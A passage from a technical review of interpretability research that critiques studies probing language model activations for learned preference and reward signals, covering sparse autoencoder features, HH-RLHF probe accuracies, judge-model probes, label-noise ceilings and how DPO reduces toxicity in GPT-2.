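Marks and colleagues also examined the probe's inputs for GPT-Neo-125m with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, without using labels. The first direction accounted for 97% of the variance, and the positive and negative texts differed mainly along it. They correctly present this as a sign that the data have enough structure for accurate classification. But it also means the probe's task was very easy, because a single number computed without labels already separates most of the texts.

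It is also strange for the difference to take up 97% of the variance if the probe is supposed to detect a learned preference. The fine-tuning was light, so it would probably leave only a modest trace among everything else the model represents about a text, such as its topic, grammar and style. The 97% more likely reflects a crude difference in how the two kinds of text were written or processed.

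The toxicity task makes the problem plain. It uses the same kind of rewrites with the positive and negative labels swapped, and swapping the labels has no effect on how well a linear probe can do. If the original probe computes σ(w·h + b) as the probability of a positive label, a probe with weights −w and constant −b computes

σ(−w·h − b) = 1 − σ(w·h + b).

Every text that the first probe classified correctly, the second one classifies correctly under the swapped labels.

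If the fine-tuning had failed completely and left each model unchanged, a probe would still score about 99.9% on both tasks by detecting toxic text, which it would call negative on the helpful and harmless task and positive on the toxicity task. One would then conclude that the model had learned to value both harmlessness and toxicity. In the actual results, each model's two scores differ by at most 0.1 percentage points.

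The probes' success doesn't show whether the models learned from the feedback, because a model that hadn't could also pass the test. Failure would have been informative, since a model that can't tell toxic text from polite text can hardly have learned to prefer one of them.

The paper omits a needed baseline for all three tasks, the same probe's accuracy on the starting model. With the two DPO tasks, a researcher could also train a probe on the helpful and harmless model, keep the probe's weights fixed, and run it on the toxicity-tuned version of the same model. A probe that detects what the feedback would reward should now score toxic texts highly, while one that detects harmless text should score them as low as before. A null result would be hard to interpret, because fine-tuning could have moved the relevant direction, but a clear reversal would be much better evidence that the probe recovers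 the feedback signal than anything in the table.

### The features behind the predictions

Marks and colleagues checked the sentiment probes using the autoencoder features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the task. They counted how often these features were active in words for which the probe predicted a strongly positive score (an activation delta above 3). They also set these features to zero and measured the average reward of 1,000 completions of thirty-token openings.

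| Model | Relevant features active | Average feature active | Reward before removal | Reward after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 19.0% | 9.1% | 2.07 | 1.96 |
| Pythia-160m | 19.7% | 4.1% | 1.95 | 1.69 |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 13.9% | 4.2% | 1.43 | 1.43 |

Marks and colleagues write that the relevant features are two to three times as likely to be active, but these figures give ratios of 2.1, 4.8 and 3.3, so the effect is larger than they claim in two of the three cases.

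This result is harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't report how often the relevant features are active when the probe predicts a negative score. A feature for film reviews would be active in many of the test texts whatever their sentiment, since they all come from film reviews. Such a feature could easily be active more often than the average feature without having anything to do with the probe's prediction, and GPT-4 would probably still call it relevant to writing positive film reviews. The average also covers every feature in the dictionary, including any that are almost never active, while GPT-4 judged only features that appeared in both the small and the large autoencoder. Features that appear in two separate training runs are probably more common ones.

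The removal experiment is the paper's only intervention on the model. The reward is a fifth of the summed word ratings, so a fall from 2.07 to 1.96 is a loss of about half a rating point per text, and a fall from 1.95 to 1.69 is a loss of 1.3 points. Both are smaller than the 1.9 points lost by replacing one "good" with a neutral word. For GPT-Neo-125m, the reward doesn't change at all. Marks and colleagues accurately summarise these results as "consistent or worse performance" in all cases, but their conclusion mentions only the decrease.

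The paper gives no error bars, so it's hard to say whether the smaller drop is real. It also doesn't report what happens after removing an equal number of irrelevant features. Damaging any part of a small model may make its writing worse and so lower the reward. A drop of 0.26 would mean much more if removing random features of similar strength lowered the reward by only 0.02.

The average reward of the models before fine-tuning is also missing, so we can't tell how much of the gain from fine-tuning was undone by removing the features. If Pythia-70m had earned 1.80 beforehand, it would have lost about 40% of its gain, but if it had earned 0.50, it would have lost only 7%. Even a large loss would be evidence about the features GPT-4 picked out rather than about the probe, because the experiment doesn't remove the direction the probe reads.

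GPT-4's descriptions seem to match the features reasonably well. In a small study of Pythia-70m, two of the paper's authors looked at the texts that most activated a feature and tried to pick its real description from a set of four, with the option to reject them all. Over 40 questions each, they chose correctly 67.5% and 70% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and rejected all the options about a fifth of the time. The wrong options described other features chosen at random, so the annotators often only had to tell apart things as different as film titles and hyphenated words. The distinction that matters here, between a feature for positive sentiment and one for reward, would be a much harder test.

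### Comparisons with the starting model

The project compared features before and after fine-tuning, but not with the probes. In the first version of the paper, Marks and colleagues had GPT-4 describe features from the starting and tuned models, then added up the absolute VADER ratings of the words in the descriptions. The total rose from 58.1 to 90.9 for Pythia-70m, from 43.4 to 68.1 for Pythia-160m, and from 58.5 to 80.6 for Pythia-410m, a larger model from the same family.

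All three totals went up, which is consistent with the models becoming more sensitive to sentiment after fine-tuning. But the totals reflect GPT-4's word choice as much as the models. A longer description can score higher because it has more words, and because the totals use the ratings' absolute values, a feature for harsh criticism counts as much as one for praise. Marks and colleagues call the total a proxy, and the conference version of the paper omits it.

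That version keeps a related comparison in an appendix. The researchers trained Pythia-70m with a reward from a sentiment classifier instead of the word table. Of fifty features sampled from the tuned model, GPT-4 described 21 as detecting opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 for the starting model. A simple test of the difference between the two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.09.

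Marks and colleagues write that this evidence can't show the model has "properly internalized the reward model on which it was trained". They also doubt that 13 of 50 features in an ordinary language model are about opinions on films. They activated the features only with film reviews, so GPT-4 could easily mistake a feature that represents criticism in general for one specific to criticism of films.

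In the main text, they acknowledge the broader limitation that their method gives no mechanistic explanation. It lists features that go along with predicted feedback, but doesn't show how these features interact or change the feedback the model can expect. They suggest that future work could study circuits, groups of connected components that carry out a computation together.

### Reviews and later work

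The paper passed peer review and appeared in the main conference track of NeurIPS 2024. There doesn't seem to be a published replication, so its results rest on one team's experiments with small models.

Later researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to reward models that score replies directly. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, look for safety-related features by comparing a reward model's activations for chosen and rejected replies. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that a developer can change the model's preferences by editing the weights on individual features. These projects avoid the main difficulty that Marks and colleagues faced. Because a reward model has to compute a score for each reply, researchers know the score is there and can study which features produce it. A tuned language model only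 has to write replies that score well, and it may be able to do that without computing the score.

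## How often can a probe pick the reply people preferred?

Probes are far less accurate on real preference pairs than on the texts Marks and colleagues constructed, for which they reported 99.8–100% accuracy. On HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset they used for one of their DPO tasks, a linear probe picks the preferred reply in about 61% of pairs and a small neural network in about 65%.

In most of these studies, the researchers ran the replies through a finished model and trained a probe on its activations, without first tuning the model on the labels they wanted to predict. The accuracy therefore measures how well a probe can predict people's preferences from a language model's activations, not how much the model learned from that feedback. A developer may have trained the model on similar data earlier, since HH-RLHF has been public since 2022, but the accuracy alone can't distinguish the effect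 of that data from the effect of ordinary text.

### A linear probe on HH-RLHF

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), a single-author preprint now in its third version, reports the most careful measurement. It uses Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its stack of 48 layers four times for every token. Kirin calls these runs loops, records the 2,048 activations at the end of each one, and averages them over the last 384 tokens of the conversation.

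The two texts in an HH-RLHF pair differ only in the assistant's final reply. Kirin fitted the probes on 32,000 pairs and tested them on 8,000 others. The main probe is a logistic regression on the difference between the two replies' vectors.

| Method | Pairs in which it picks the preferred reply |
|---|---|
| Choose the longer reply | 51.8% |
| Linear probe trained on single replies | 60.8% |
| Linear probe trained on differences | 61.5% |
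| Small network that scores each reply separately | 64.9% |
| Small network that reads both replies together | 65.6% |

These figures are for the last loop, and each has a margin of error of about one point. Giving the linear probes all four loops didn't help.

A regression on the differences in length and in the overall size of the vectors reaches only 52.9% accuracy, so the probes aren't simply measuring length. Kirin points out that a probe could still use length in subtler ways, and detecting this would require a test on replies of matched length.

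The probe trained on single replies gets 60.8% when it ranks the two replies in a pair, but only 54.9% when it labels one reply as chosen or rejected. This gap is expected under the Bradley-Terry model, because preference labels don't set a common zero point across prompts.

### Two scores or one comparison?

Kirin's first version claimed that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies, not as a property of each. The evidence was that a probe on differences did far better than one on single replies. But no experiment with linear probes can support this claim, because

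w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B.

The left side is the probe on differences, and the right side is the probe that scores each reply separately and subtracts one score from the other. The two probes can therefore produce the same rankings, and they differ only in how the researcher fits the weights w.

Any method that gives each reply a fixed score also has to rank replies consistently, so if A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. People's choices could in principle be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of weights could reproduce all three preferences.

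A nonlinear network can compare two replies without giving each its own score. Kirin's pair network computes ½[g(A,B) − g(B,A)], where g takes in both replies at once. Swapping the replies reverses the sign, as it should.

The pair network beat the network that scores replies separately by 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 1.4. Kirin counts this difference as unresolved under a rule fixed before the networks were trained. In two secondary comparisons, the pair network trailed by 0.3 points with all four loops, and the difference was 0.0 points on another version of Ouro. Scoring each reply separately seems to lose little accuracy here, though Kirin tested only one family of small networks.

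Nonlinearity itself helps more. The network that scores each reply separately beats the linear probe by 3.3 points. About one point of that gain comes from the network's input, which Kirin compressed to 512 numbers. A linear probe on the same compressed input gets 62.5%.

### How the first version reached 95.2%

Kirin's first version reported 95.2% for an evaluator network with 4.7 million parameters and 84.5% for a linear probe. Kirin has withdrawn both figures. The mistakes behind these figures are easy to repeat, and the usual checks didn't catch them.

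**Order of the replies.** The evaluator takes two replies in order, and a positive score means the first is better. Kirin trained it with the replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. The trained evaluator gave a bonus of about 1.26 to whichever reply came first.

Suppose the evaluator wrongly favours the rejected reply by 0.3 on content.

- Preferred reply first: −0.3 + 1.26 = 0.96, which is positive and so counts as correct
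- Preferred reply second: 0.3 + 1.26 = 1.56, which is positive and so picks the rejected reply
- Half the difference: ½(0.96 − 1.56) = −0.3, which cancels the bonus and exposes the mistake

On the 8,552 test pairs, the evaluator picks the preferred reply 94.9% of the time when that reply comes first and 19.2% of the time when it comes second. With the bonus for coming first cancelled, its accuracy is 64.7%. In 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator picks whichever reply comes first, so its choice depends on the content in only about a quarter of them.

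Kirin had checked for an order effect in the first version by swapping the replies in 100 pairs, and found a seemingly reassuring correlation of −0.94 between the original and swapped scores. This check couldn't detect the bonus, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change a correlation.

The bonus also led Kirin to a wrong conclusion about training. Accuracy seemed to rise from 83.3% to 95.2% and then fall to 62.4% over five passes through the data, and Kirin credited the learning-rate schedule with stopping at the right moment. But the rise and fall came from changes in the bonus. With both orders scored, accuracy rises only slightly, from 63.7% to 65.3%.

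**Pairs split between training and test.** For the linear probe, Kirin turned each pair into two examples, the difference d with a positive label and −d with a negative one, then divided the examples at random between training and test. Many test examples were therefore mirror images of training examples. If w·d is positive, w·(−d) is negative, so whenever the probe had memorised a training example, it also classified the mirror image correctly. Keeping both examples from each pair on the same side of the split lowers the probe's accuracy from 84.5% to 61.5%.

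The same mistake pushed the probe on single replies down to 21.75%, far below chance. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply from the pair was in the training data with the opposite label. Both replies come from the same conversation, so the probe tended to give the test reply the other reply's label. Kirin published this result in the first version as the main evidence that preference is a comparison.

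**Missing endings.** The second version fixed the split but cut long conversations to their first 384 tokens, which often removed the only part that differs between the two conversations in a pair. This made the inputs identical in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs, and another 34 pairs had identical texts to begin with. The probe gave all 649 pairs a score of zero, and each counted as an error.

The reported accuracy of 56.5% corresponds to about 4,520 correct pairs, which is 61.5% of the 7,351 pairs that the probe could tell apart. Counting each tie as half correct gives 60.6% overall, the same as the probe gets on all four loops when Kirin keeps the end of each conversation instead of the beginning.

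The corrected figures still come from one model family and one dataset. They are more believable than most because Kirin published the code, the result for each pair, and a list of every claim that changed.

### Probes on models that act as judges

Developers often ask a language model which of two replies is better. A probe on such a judge's activations can replace its stated verdict.

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) write two prompts for each pair of replies. Both prompts contain both replies, but one ends by stating that Choice 1 is better and the other that Choice 2 is better. They take the activation at the final token of each prompt and subtract the average activation for that ending, to remove the effect of the words "1" and "2" themselves. They then subtract one result from the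 other, which largely cancels whatever the two prompts have in common.

One kind of probe uses logistic regression on human labels. The other finds its direction without labels, by taking the one along which the differences vary most. Unlike in Kirin's experiment, the model's input includes both replies, so even a linear probe could pick up a comparison the model has already made.

On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers compared by people, both kinds of probe reach an F1 score of about 0.8. F1 combines precision and recall, and is close to accuracy when the two labels are equally common. The labels are majority votes of a panel whose members agreed 80% of the time. The probes did better than asking the model directly.

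In further tests on judging texts and common-sense reasoning, probes trained on 5,000 labelled examples beat Gemma 2 models fine-tuned on the same examples. Maiya and colleagues expect fine-tuning to beat probes with enough data.

The probes trained without labels transferred better to other tasks than the label-trained probes did. On ROCStories, where the task is to choose the more sensible ending to a story, they scored 0.98 or 0.99 whichever other dataset they were trained on, while the label-trained probes ranged from 0.71 to 0.99. The probes trained without labels found nearly the same direction on most of the datasets, which suggests a general signal for which option is correct. Every model in the study was already instruction-tuned, and most were preference-tuned too, so the results don't show where this signal came from.

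*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) compares probes with the verdicts of 50 open models on eight benchmarks. The table shows averages over the 50 judges for six of the benchmarks. The verdicts combine judgments made with the replies in both orders. The length-only column shows how well a classifier does when given only the replies' lengths.

| Benchmark | Length only | Judge's verdict | Probe |
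|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar (adversarial part) | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

In each pair in LLMBar's adversarial part, the worse answer looks better. The judges do worse than chance on these pairs, while the probe picks the better answer 84.6% of the time. Always choosing the shorter answer gets 79.9%, so the probe's score is not strong evidence that it recovered hidden knowledge.

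Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore remove from the activations whatever nine surface features, including length, can predict. The probe still reaches 68.6% accuracy, compared with 50.7% when they shuffle the labels. Some of the signal evidently goes beyond the features they measured, but those features account for a good part of the headline figure.

Across the eight benchmarks, the better length predicts the label, the more the probe improves on a single verdict (rank correlation 0.90). The probe seems to help mainly by correcting the judges' bias toward certain surface features, and it needs labels from the same benchmark to do so. On HH-RLHF, where length does not predict the label, asking the judge to compare the replies in both orders works better than the probe.

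### Labelling 50,000 pairs with 500 labels

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) use probes to reduce the number of human labels needed. They train a linear probe on 500 labelled pairs, use it to label up to 50,000 more, and tune a model on the result. The probe's input is usually the activations at a reply's last token, from layers near the middle of the network.

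On pretrained models from three families, their probes pick the preferred reply in 57.7–61.5% of HH-RLHF pairs. Kirin's linear probe only matches the upper end despite having 64 times as many training pairs, possibly because Kirin averages the activations over the conversation as well as the reply. Galatolo and Beloucif found that including the prompt in the average made the preferred and rejected replies indistinguishable in their plots. Kirin's probe is probably harmed less, since taking differences within a pair cancels much of the shared conversation, but 61.5% may still understate what a linear probe can do.

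Asking the models directly worked about as well as guessing on HH-RLHF. The five instruction-tuned models tested, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, agreed with 47.2% to 51.2% of the labels.

Galatolo and Beloucif tested the probe's labels by using DPO to tune one version of each model on the 500 human labels and another on the 50,000 probe labels. When a separate language model compared their replies, the version tuned on probe labels won more often for four of the five models. Direct training overtook it somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels, so in this experiment direct training needed two to five times as many human labels to match the probe. The probe can't add information about what people want beyond those 500 labels, so the gain has to come from structure that was already in the activations.

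Galatolo and Beloucif also tried IPO, a variant of DPO meant to be less prone to overfitting. Some IPO models trained on the probe's labels beat models trained on all 50,000 original labels, which they attribute to IPO's tolerance of noise. This explanation is hard to believe, because on two further datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, IPO models trained on random labels beat those trained on probe labels in all ten comparisons. We can therefore infer little about the quality of the probe's labels from these results, and the training setup may be at fault.

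The DPO results make more sense. On HH-RLHF, probe labels did better than random ones for four of the five models, but only by three to seven percentage points. They always did worse than the full set of original labels.

### Why scores on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback aren't comparable

The same probes score 60.2–62.6% on UltraFeedback, about the same as on HH-RLHF, and 75.3–79.0% on Nectar. These scores do not show that preference is equally readable in UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, or that it is much more readable in Nectar.

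HH-RLHF's labels come from people, while UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4's ratings and Nectar's from GPT-4's rankings. A probe on either of the last two datasets therefore predicts GPT-4's judgement rather than people's. GPT-4's labels are likely to be more consistent than those of a crowd of people, and may be easier for other language models to reproduce. When asked directly, Qwen 3 14B agrees with 89.9% of Nectar's labels and 71.2% of UltraFeedback's, but only 47.2% of HH-RLHF's.

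*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) compares the datasets by training reward models on them after swapping the preferred and rejected replies in a growing share of the pairs. The reward models' predicted probabilities fell toward 0.5 at a smaller share of swapped pairs on HH-RLHF than on UltraFeedback, which suggests that more of the HH-RLHF labels were already unreliable. The two replies in an HH-RLHF pair also tend to be much more similar. A probe that scores 62% on HH-RLHF could therefore be achieving much of what is attainable, while one with the same score on UltraFeedback is clearly missing a good deal of the preference information.

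### How high could the score go?

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) tuned the whole of Qwen3.5-9B on HH-RLHF's preference labels with DPO. The tuned model's implicit reward ranked the preferred reply higher in about 69% of test pairs. That is 19 points above chance, compared with 11.5 for Kirin's linear probe and about 15 for the small network that scores each reply separately. The comparison is rough because the tuned model is more than three times as large as Ouro, had five times as many training pairs, and was tested on different pairs.

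Label noise limits how accurate any method can be, but the limit must be higher than the roughly 63% agreement rate between HH-RLHF annotators, because the tuned model reaches 69%. The agreement rate therefore doesn't support the conclusion Galatolo and Beloucif draw from it, that their probe is close to the limit.

If every pair is equally noisy, as in the earlier calculation for Ouyang and colleagues' labelers, 63% agreement goes with a ceiling of about 75.5%. The ceiling is lower if the disagreement is concentrated in some of the pairs. Suppose everyone agrees on 26% of the pairs and the rest are coin flips. Two annotators then agree 63% of the time, and a perfect probe also scores 63%. All other mixtures with the same agreement rate fall in between, so the rate alone puts the ceiling somewhere from 63% to about 75.5%. The tuned model's result suggests that it is at least 69%. (A probe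 could go higher still if it could tell from the text who had labelled a pair and knew that person's tastes.)

Mukherjee and Sitaram similarly point out that agreement between people doesn't cap a probe's accuracy. On MT-Bench, their probe reaches 75.6%, well above the 64.6% agreement they report. But noise still limits accuracy, and the same calculation puts that limit at no more than 77% for single labels, so their probe would have little room to improve. The 80% agreement that Maiya and colleagues cite for the same benchmark would give a higher limit. The two agreement figures may differ in how they count ties.

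Collecting several labels for each pair raises the ceiling on a probe's accuracy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study of summaries, single labels agreed with the researchers' own choices 72% of the time, and the majority of three labels agreed 77% of the time. The researchers still usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons.

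Some of a probe's apparent errors are probably errors in the labels. Song and colleagues searched the HH-RLHF test split for suspicious pairs and had Gemini 3.1 Pro check them. Preference-tuned models disagreed with 73–83% of the labels that Gemini classified as wrong, and with 87–95% of the labels that language models from three different families all classified as wrong. "Wrong" here means only that language models rejected the choice, and the annotator may sincerely have preferred that reply.

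Repairing or removing the flagged pairs in the training data raised the tuned model's test accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.6 points. Most of its remaining errors must have other causes, and ordinary disagreement between people is probably a large one.

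## Does the probe read what fine-tuning taught or what the model already knew?

A probe can predict feedback from a model's activations even if the model was never trained on feedback. GPT-2 medium was trained only to predict web text. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a linear probe on its activations that distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. If they had probed the model only after tuning it against toxicity, the same accuracy would have looked like a result of the tuning.

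Few studies report how well the same kind of probe does on the model before fine-tuning. The broadest comparison so far suggests that most of what a probe reads was already in the model then, but its experiments have serious problems.

### Six tuning methods and their starting models

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. They used PPO, DPO and four newer methods:

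- SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't measure the model's probabilities against the starting model's.
- ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary instruction training.
- GRPO has the model write several replies to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable.
- KTO learns from single replies marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

For each model, they took 10,000 preference pairs and trained a linear probe at every layer on the difference between the two replies' activations. The table shows the accuracy at the best layer.

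| | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that KTO and GRPO make preferences easier to read from the activations, PPO and SimPO make them neither easier nor harder to read, and DPO and ORPO make them harder to read in two of the three models.

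Even if we take the figures at face value, tuning accounts for less than half of the probe's lead over chance. The probe on the KTO version of SmolLM3 scores 42.2 points above chance, and the probe on the starting model scores 26.6 points above chance, which is 63% of that lead. The share is 75% for Llama and 83% for Qwen.

The starting models were already instruction-tuned, probably on preference data too, so we can't tell from the first row of the table how much of the signal comes from ordinary text and how much from earlier feedback. To find out, we would have to probe the pretrained versions on the same pairs.

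### Did the tuning cause the differences?

The flat results for PPO and SimPO may only mean that the models hardly changed. Sinha and colleagues tuned them with LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains small extra matrices, in this case only in the attention layers. For DPO, SimPO and KTO, they set the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to 5 × 10⁻⁷. That rate is common for training all of a model's weights, but practitioners usually use one at least ten times higher for LoRA.

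UltraFeedback has roughly 60,000 prompts, so one pass in batches of 32 takes about 2,000 steps. The optimiser moves each weight by about the learning rate or less at each step, so each weight changes by at most about 0.001 in total. PPO used a learning rate six times higher, but it also penalised drift from the starting model. On MT-Bench, the PPO models' average scores differ from the starting models' by at most 0.1 points out of 10.

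Light training can't explain the KTO result, though, and makes it harder to believe. KTO used the same learning rate and LoRA settings as DPO, and also made a single pass over the data. On SmolLM3, the probe's accuracy rose by 0.1 points with DPO and by 15.6 points with KTO. The KTO models' behaviour didn't improve either, since their MT-Bench averages fell by 0.02 to 0.14 points.

Sinha and colleagues attribute KTO's gain to a loss function that penalises bad replies more strongly than it rewards good ones, but the settings in their appendix weight both equally, at 1.0.

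The data used for probing could be responsible instead. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned models on one version of UltraFeedback for DPO and SimPO, another for PPO and GRPO, and a third for KTO. They don't give the version for ORPO. According to the appendix, they probed each model on pairs from the "corresponding" data. If so, the KTO probes used different pairs from the others, possibly much easier ones. The KTO version contains single replies, and they don't explain how they turned these into pairs.

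The choice of version can't explain all the differences in accuracy. PPO and GRPO share a version, yet only GRPO's accuracy differs from the starting model's. DPO and SimPO also share a version with each other, but their accuracies are four points apart on Llama and Qwen. GRPO is the most likely to show a real effect, partly because it ran without a drift penalty and so could change the model more.

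The paper is also inconsistent about which token the activations come from. In the main text it is the last token of each reply, but in the appendix it is the last token of the prompt. In these models, tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so activations at the last token of the prompt don't depend on the reply. If the activations came from there, two replies to the same prompt would have identical activations, their difference would be zero, and no probe could do better than 50%. The reported accuracies must therefore come from tokens in the replies or from pairs with different prompts. If the prompts differ, as they may for KTO, the probe could be picking up those differences.

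The accuracies are high even for the starting models. Galatolo and Beloucif's linear probes reached only 60–63% on UltraFeedback, though they were trained on just 500 pairs. The splitting mistake that inflated Kirin's first results could be one reason for the high accuracies. Sinha and colleagues also use mirror-image examples, and they test with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. They don't report whether they kept each example in the same fold as its mirror image. If they didn't, about four in five test examples had their mirror image in the training data.

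Despite these problems, the result for ORPO on Llama indicates that a model can carry a good deal of information about which reply is better while writing very bad replies itself. Tuning lowered the model's MT-Bench average from 6.33 to 2.12, but a probe on its activations still picks the preferred reply 78.6% of the time.

Probing each starting model on the same pairs as its tuned versions, and keeping both copies of each pair on the same side of the split, would settle most of these doubts.

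### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, call their random-label test a control task. They developed it for part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. In the control task, every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears, so the probe has to memorise the tags word by word. The measure of interest is

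selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

A probe with 97% accuracy on real tags and 92% on random tags has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its 97% is weak evidence that the activations represent grammar. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could change their order. In ELMo, an early language model, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on the second, but Hewitt and Liang found that the second layer's probes were substantially more selective.

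The same design would work for the sentiment task of Marks and colleagues. A researcher could give each word in the lexicon a random rating, train a probe on some sentences, and test it on the same words in other sentences. With preference pairs, which rarely recur, random labels could instead provide an easy check on the accuracies in the table above. A probe can't predict a random label for a pair it has never seen, so accuracy clearly above 50% would mean that information had leaked from the training data into the test.

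Two later papers criticise control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the word-level task. The table returns the tag each word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common tag is wrong for 80% of those, the table is right for 96% of the test words. This random task may therefore be too easy to stand in for a real linguistic one.

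*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task with random labels depends only on the probe. When its experiments replaced a trained language model with one that had random weights, this accuracy dropped substantially. The activations evidently affect how easily words can be memorised. This matters when comparing a starting model with a tuned one, because fine-tuning could change selectivity just by making individual words easier or harder to tell apart.

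*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property, but they may have encoded it before fine-tuning. For example, Lee and colleagues' toxicity probe would probably pass a control task easily on a model that had received no feedback.

### Moving a probe between models

A more direct test is to train a probe on either the fine-tuned model or the starting model and run it on the other without retraining it. If a probe trained on the fine-tuned model does just as well on the starting model, it relies on something that was there before fine-tuning.

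Suppose a probe trained on the tuned model scores 70% on that model but 62% on the starting model, while a probe trained on the starting model scores 62% on both. The starting model's signal has survived the tuning, and the tuned model has an additional signal that the first probe can use. The 70% alone would not show this, and neither would comparing the two probes' scores on their own models, since the probes could be reading entirely different things.

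A drop is harder to interpret than a success, because fine-tuning may have moved an old signal to a slightly different direction without adding anything to it. To check, researchers can fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's on unrelated text, apply it before the probe, and see whether the probe's performance recovers. The two models are usually similar enough to make this worth trying, since fine-tuning begins from the starting model's weights. Researchers have also found some behavioural directions that stay the same between pretrained and instruction-tuned models.

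### Opposite rewards

A researcher could also tune two copies of the same model on the same pairs, with the preferred and rejected labels swapped for one copy. The copies then train on identical text and differ only in which replies the feedback rewarded. The researcher trains a probe on one copy and runs it unchanged on the other. The probe should rank the replies the same way in both copies if it reads a concept such as politeness, but its ranking should reverse if it reads the feedback signal.

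The probe's weights have to stay fixed because a newly trained probe could reverse them, as in the toxicity task of Marks and colleagues.

Swapping the labels for only some topics would be better still. If the feedback rewards politeness in answers about cooking and rudeness in answers about travel, the cooking answers show whether the probe still works on the second model. Without them, if the probe's output didn't reverse, the reason could just be that fine-tuning had moved the relevant direction.

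The cleanest experiment would reward something the starting model can't know. A researcher could give each word in a lexicon a random rating, tune a model on those ratings with PPO, train a probe on half of the words, and test it on the other half. On the starting model, the probe has to score at chance, because nothing about the held-out words predicts their ratings. If it does better on the tuned model, the information must have come from the fine-tuning. If it doesn't, the result would be harder to interpret, since the model might learn to write each rewarded word more often without representing the rewarded words in any shared way.

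No published study seems to use transferred probes or opposite rewards to test for the feedback signal, although neither needs much more computing power than existing experiments.

### What DPO changed in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues then studied how DPO tuning affected toxicity in GPT-2 medium. They built 24,576 preference pairs from Wikipedia prompts. For each prompt, GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuation normally and the rejected one while a steering method pushed its activations toward what the toxicity probe detects. A direction already in the model before tuning therefore helped define the feedback.

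The tuning lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, but it barely changed the weights. Every parameter array in the tuned model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original.

An MLP layer's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each weighted by that neuron's activation. Lee and colleagues had found vectors that make toxic words more probable. DPO barely altered these vectors, but it changed how strongly the model activated them. Many tiny weight changes in earlier layers added up to a fairly consistent shift in the residual stream, away from the region where the toxic neurons activate. When the researchers made seven of these neurons ten times as sensitive to their input, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458.

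Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested how much of the drop in toxicity comes from toxic neurons becoming less active. They repeated the tuning on GPT-2 medium and three larger models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. In each untuned model, they then set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations from the tuned version. In GPT-2, this lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465, while DPO lowered it to 0.210. The change in these neurons therefore accounts for 0.080 of the 0.335 drop, or 24%. In the other models, it accounts for 2.5%, 3.1% and 16.5%.

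The rest of the effect is spread across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of them contribute less to the toxic direction, and the others contribute more. Yang and colleagues reproduced most or all of DPO's effect by copying over the activations of every neuron in the first group. This result is partly due to how they chose the neurons, because we would expect a large reduction when the neurons whose contribution rose are left out.

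Both studies describe a model that recognised toxicity all along and learned to steer away from it. The usual probes for preference pairs could miss such a change completely. If fine-tuning adds the same shift δ to the activations for both replies, then

(h_A + δ) − (h_B + δ) = h_A − h_B.

If fine-tuning shifts the activations for both replies by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the probe's accuracy. In practice, the shift varies somewhat from text to text, so it won't cancel perfectly. Still, equal accuracy before and after tuning doesn't mean the tuning had no effect on the activations.

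### Probing the difference between two models

Another approach is to run the same text through both models and subtract the starting model's activations from the tuned model's:

δ(x) = h_tuned(x) − h_start(x).

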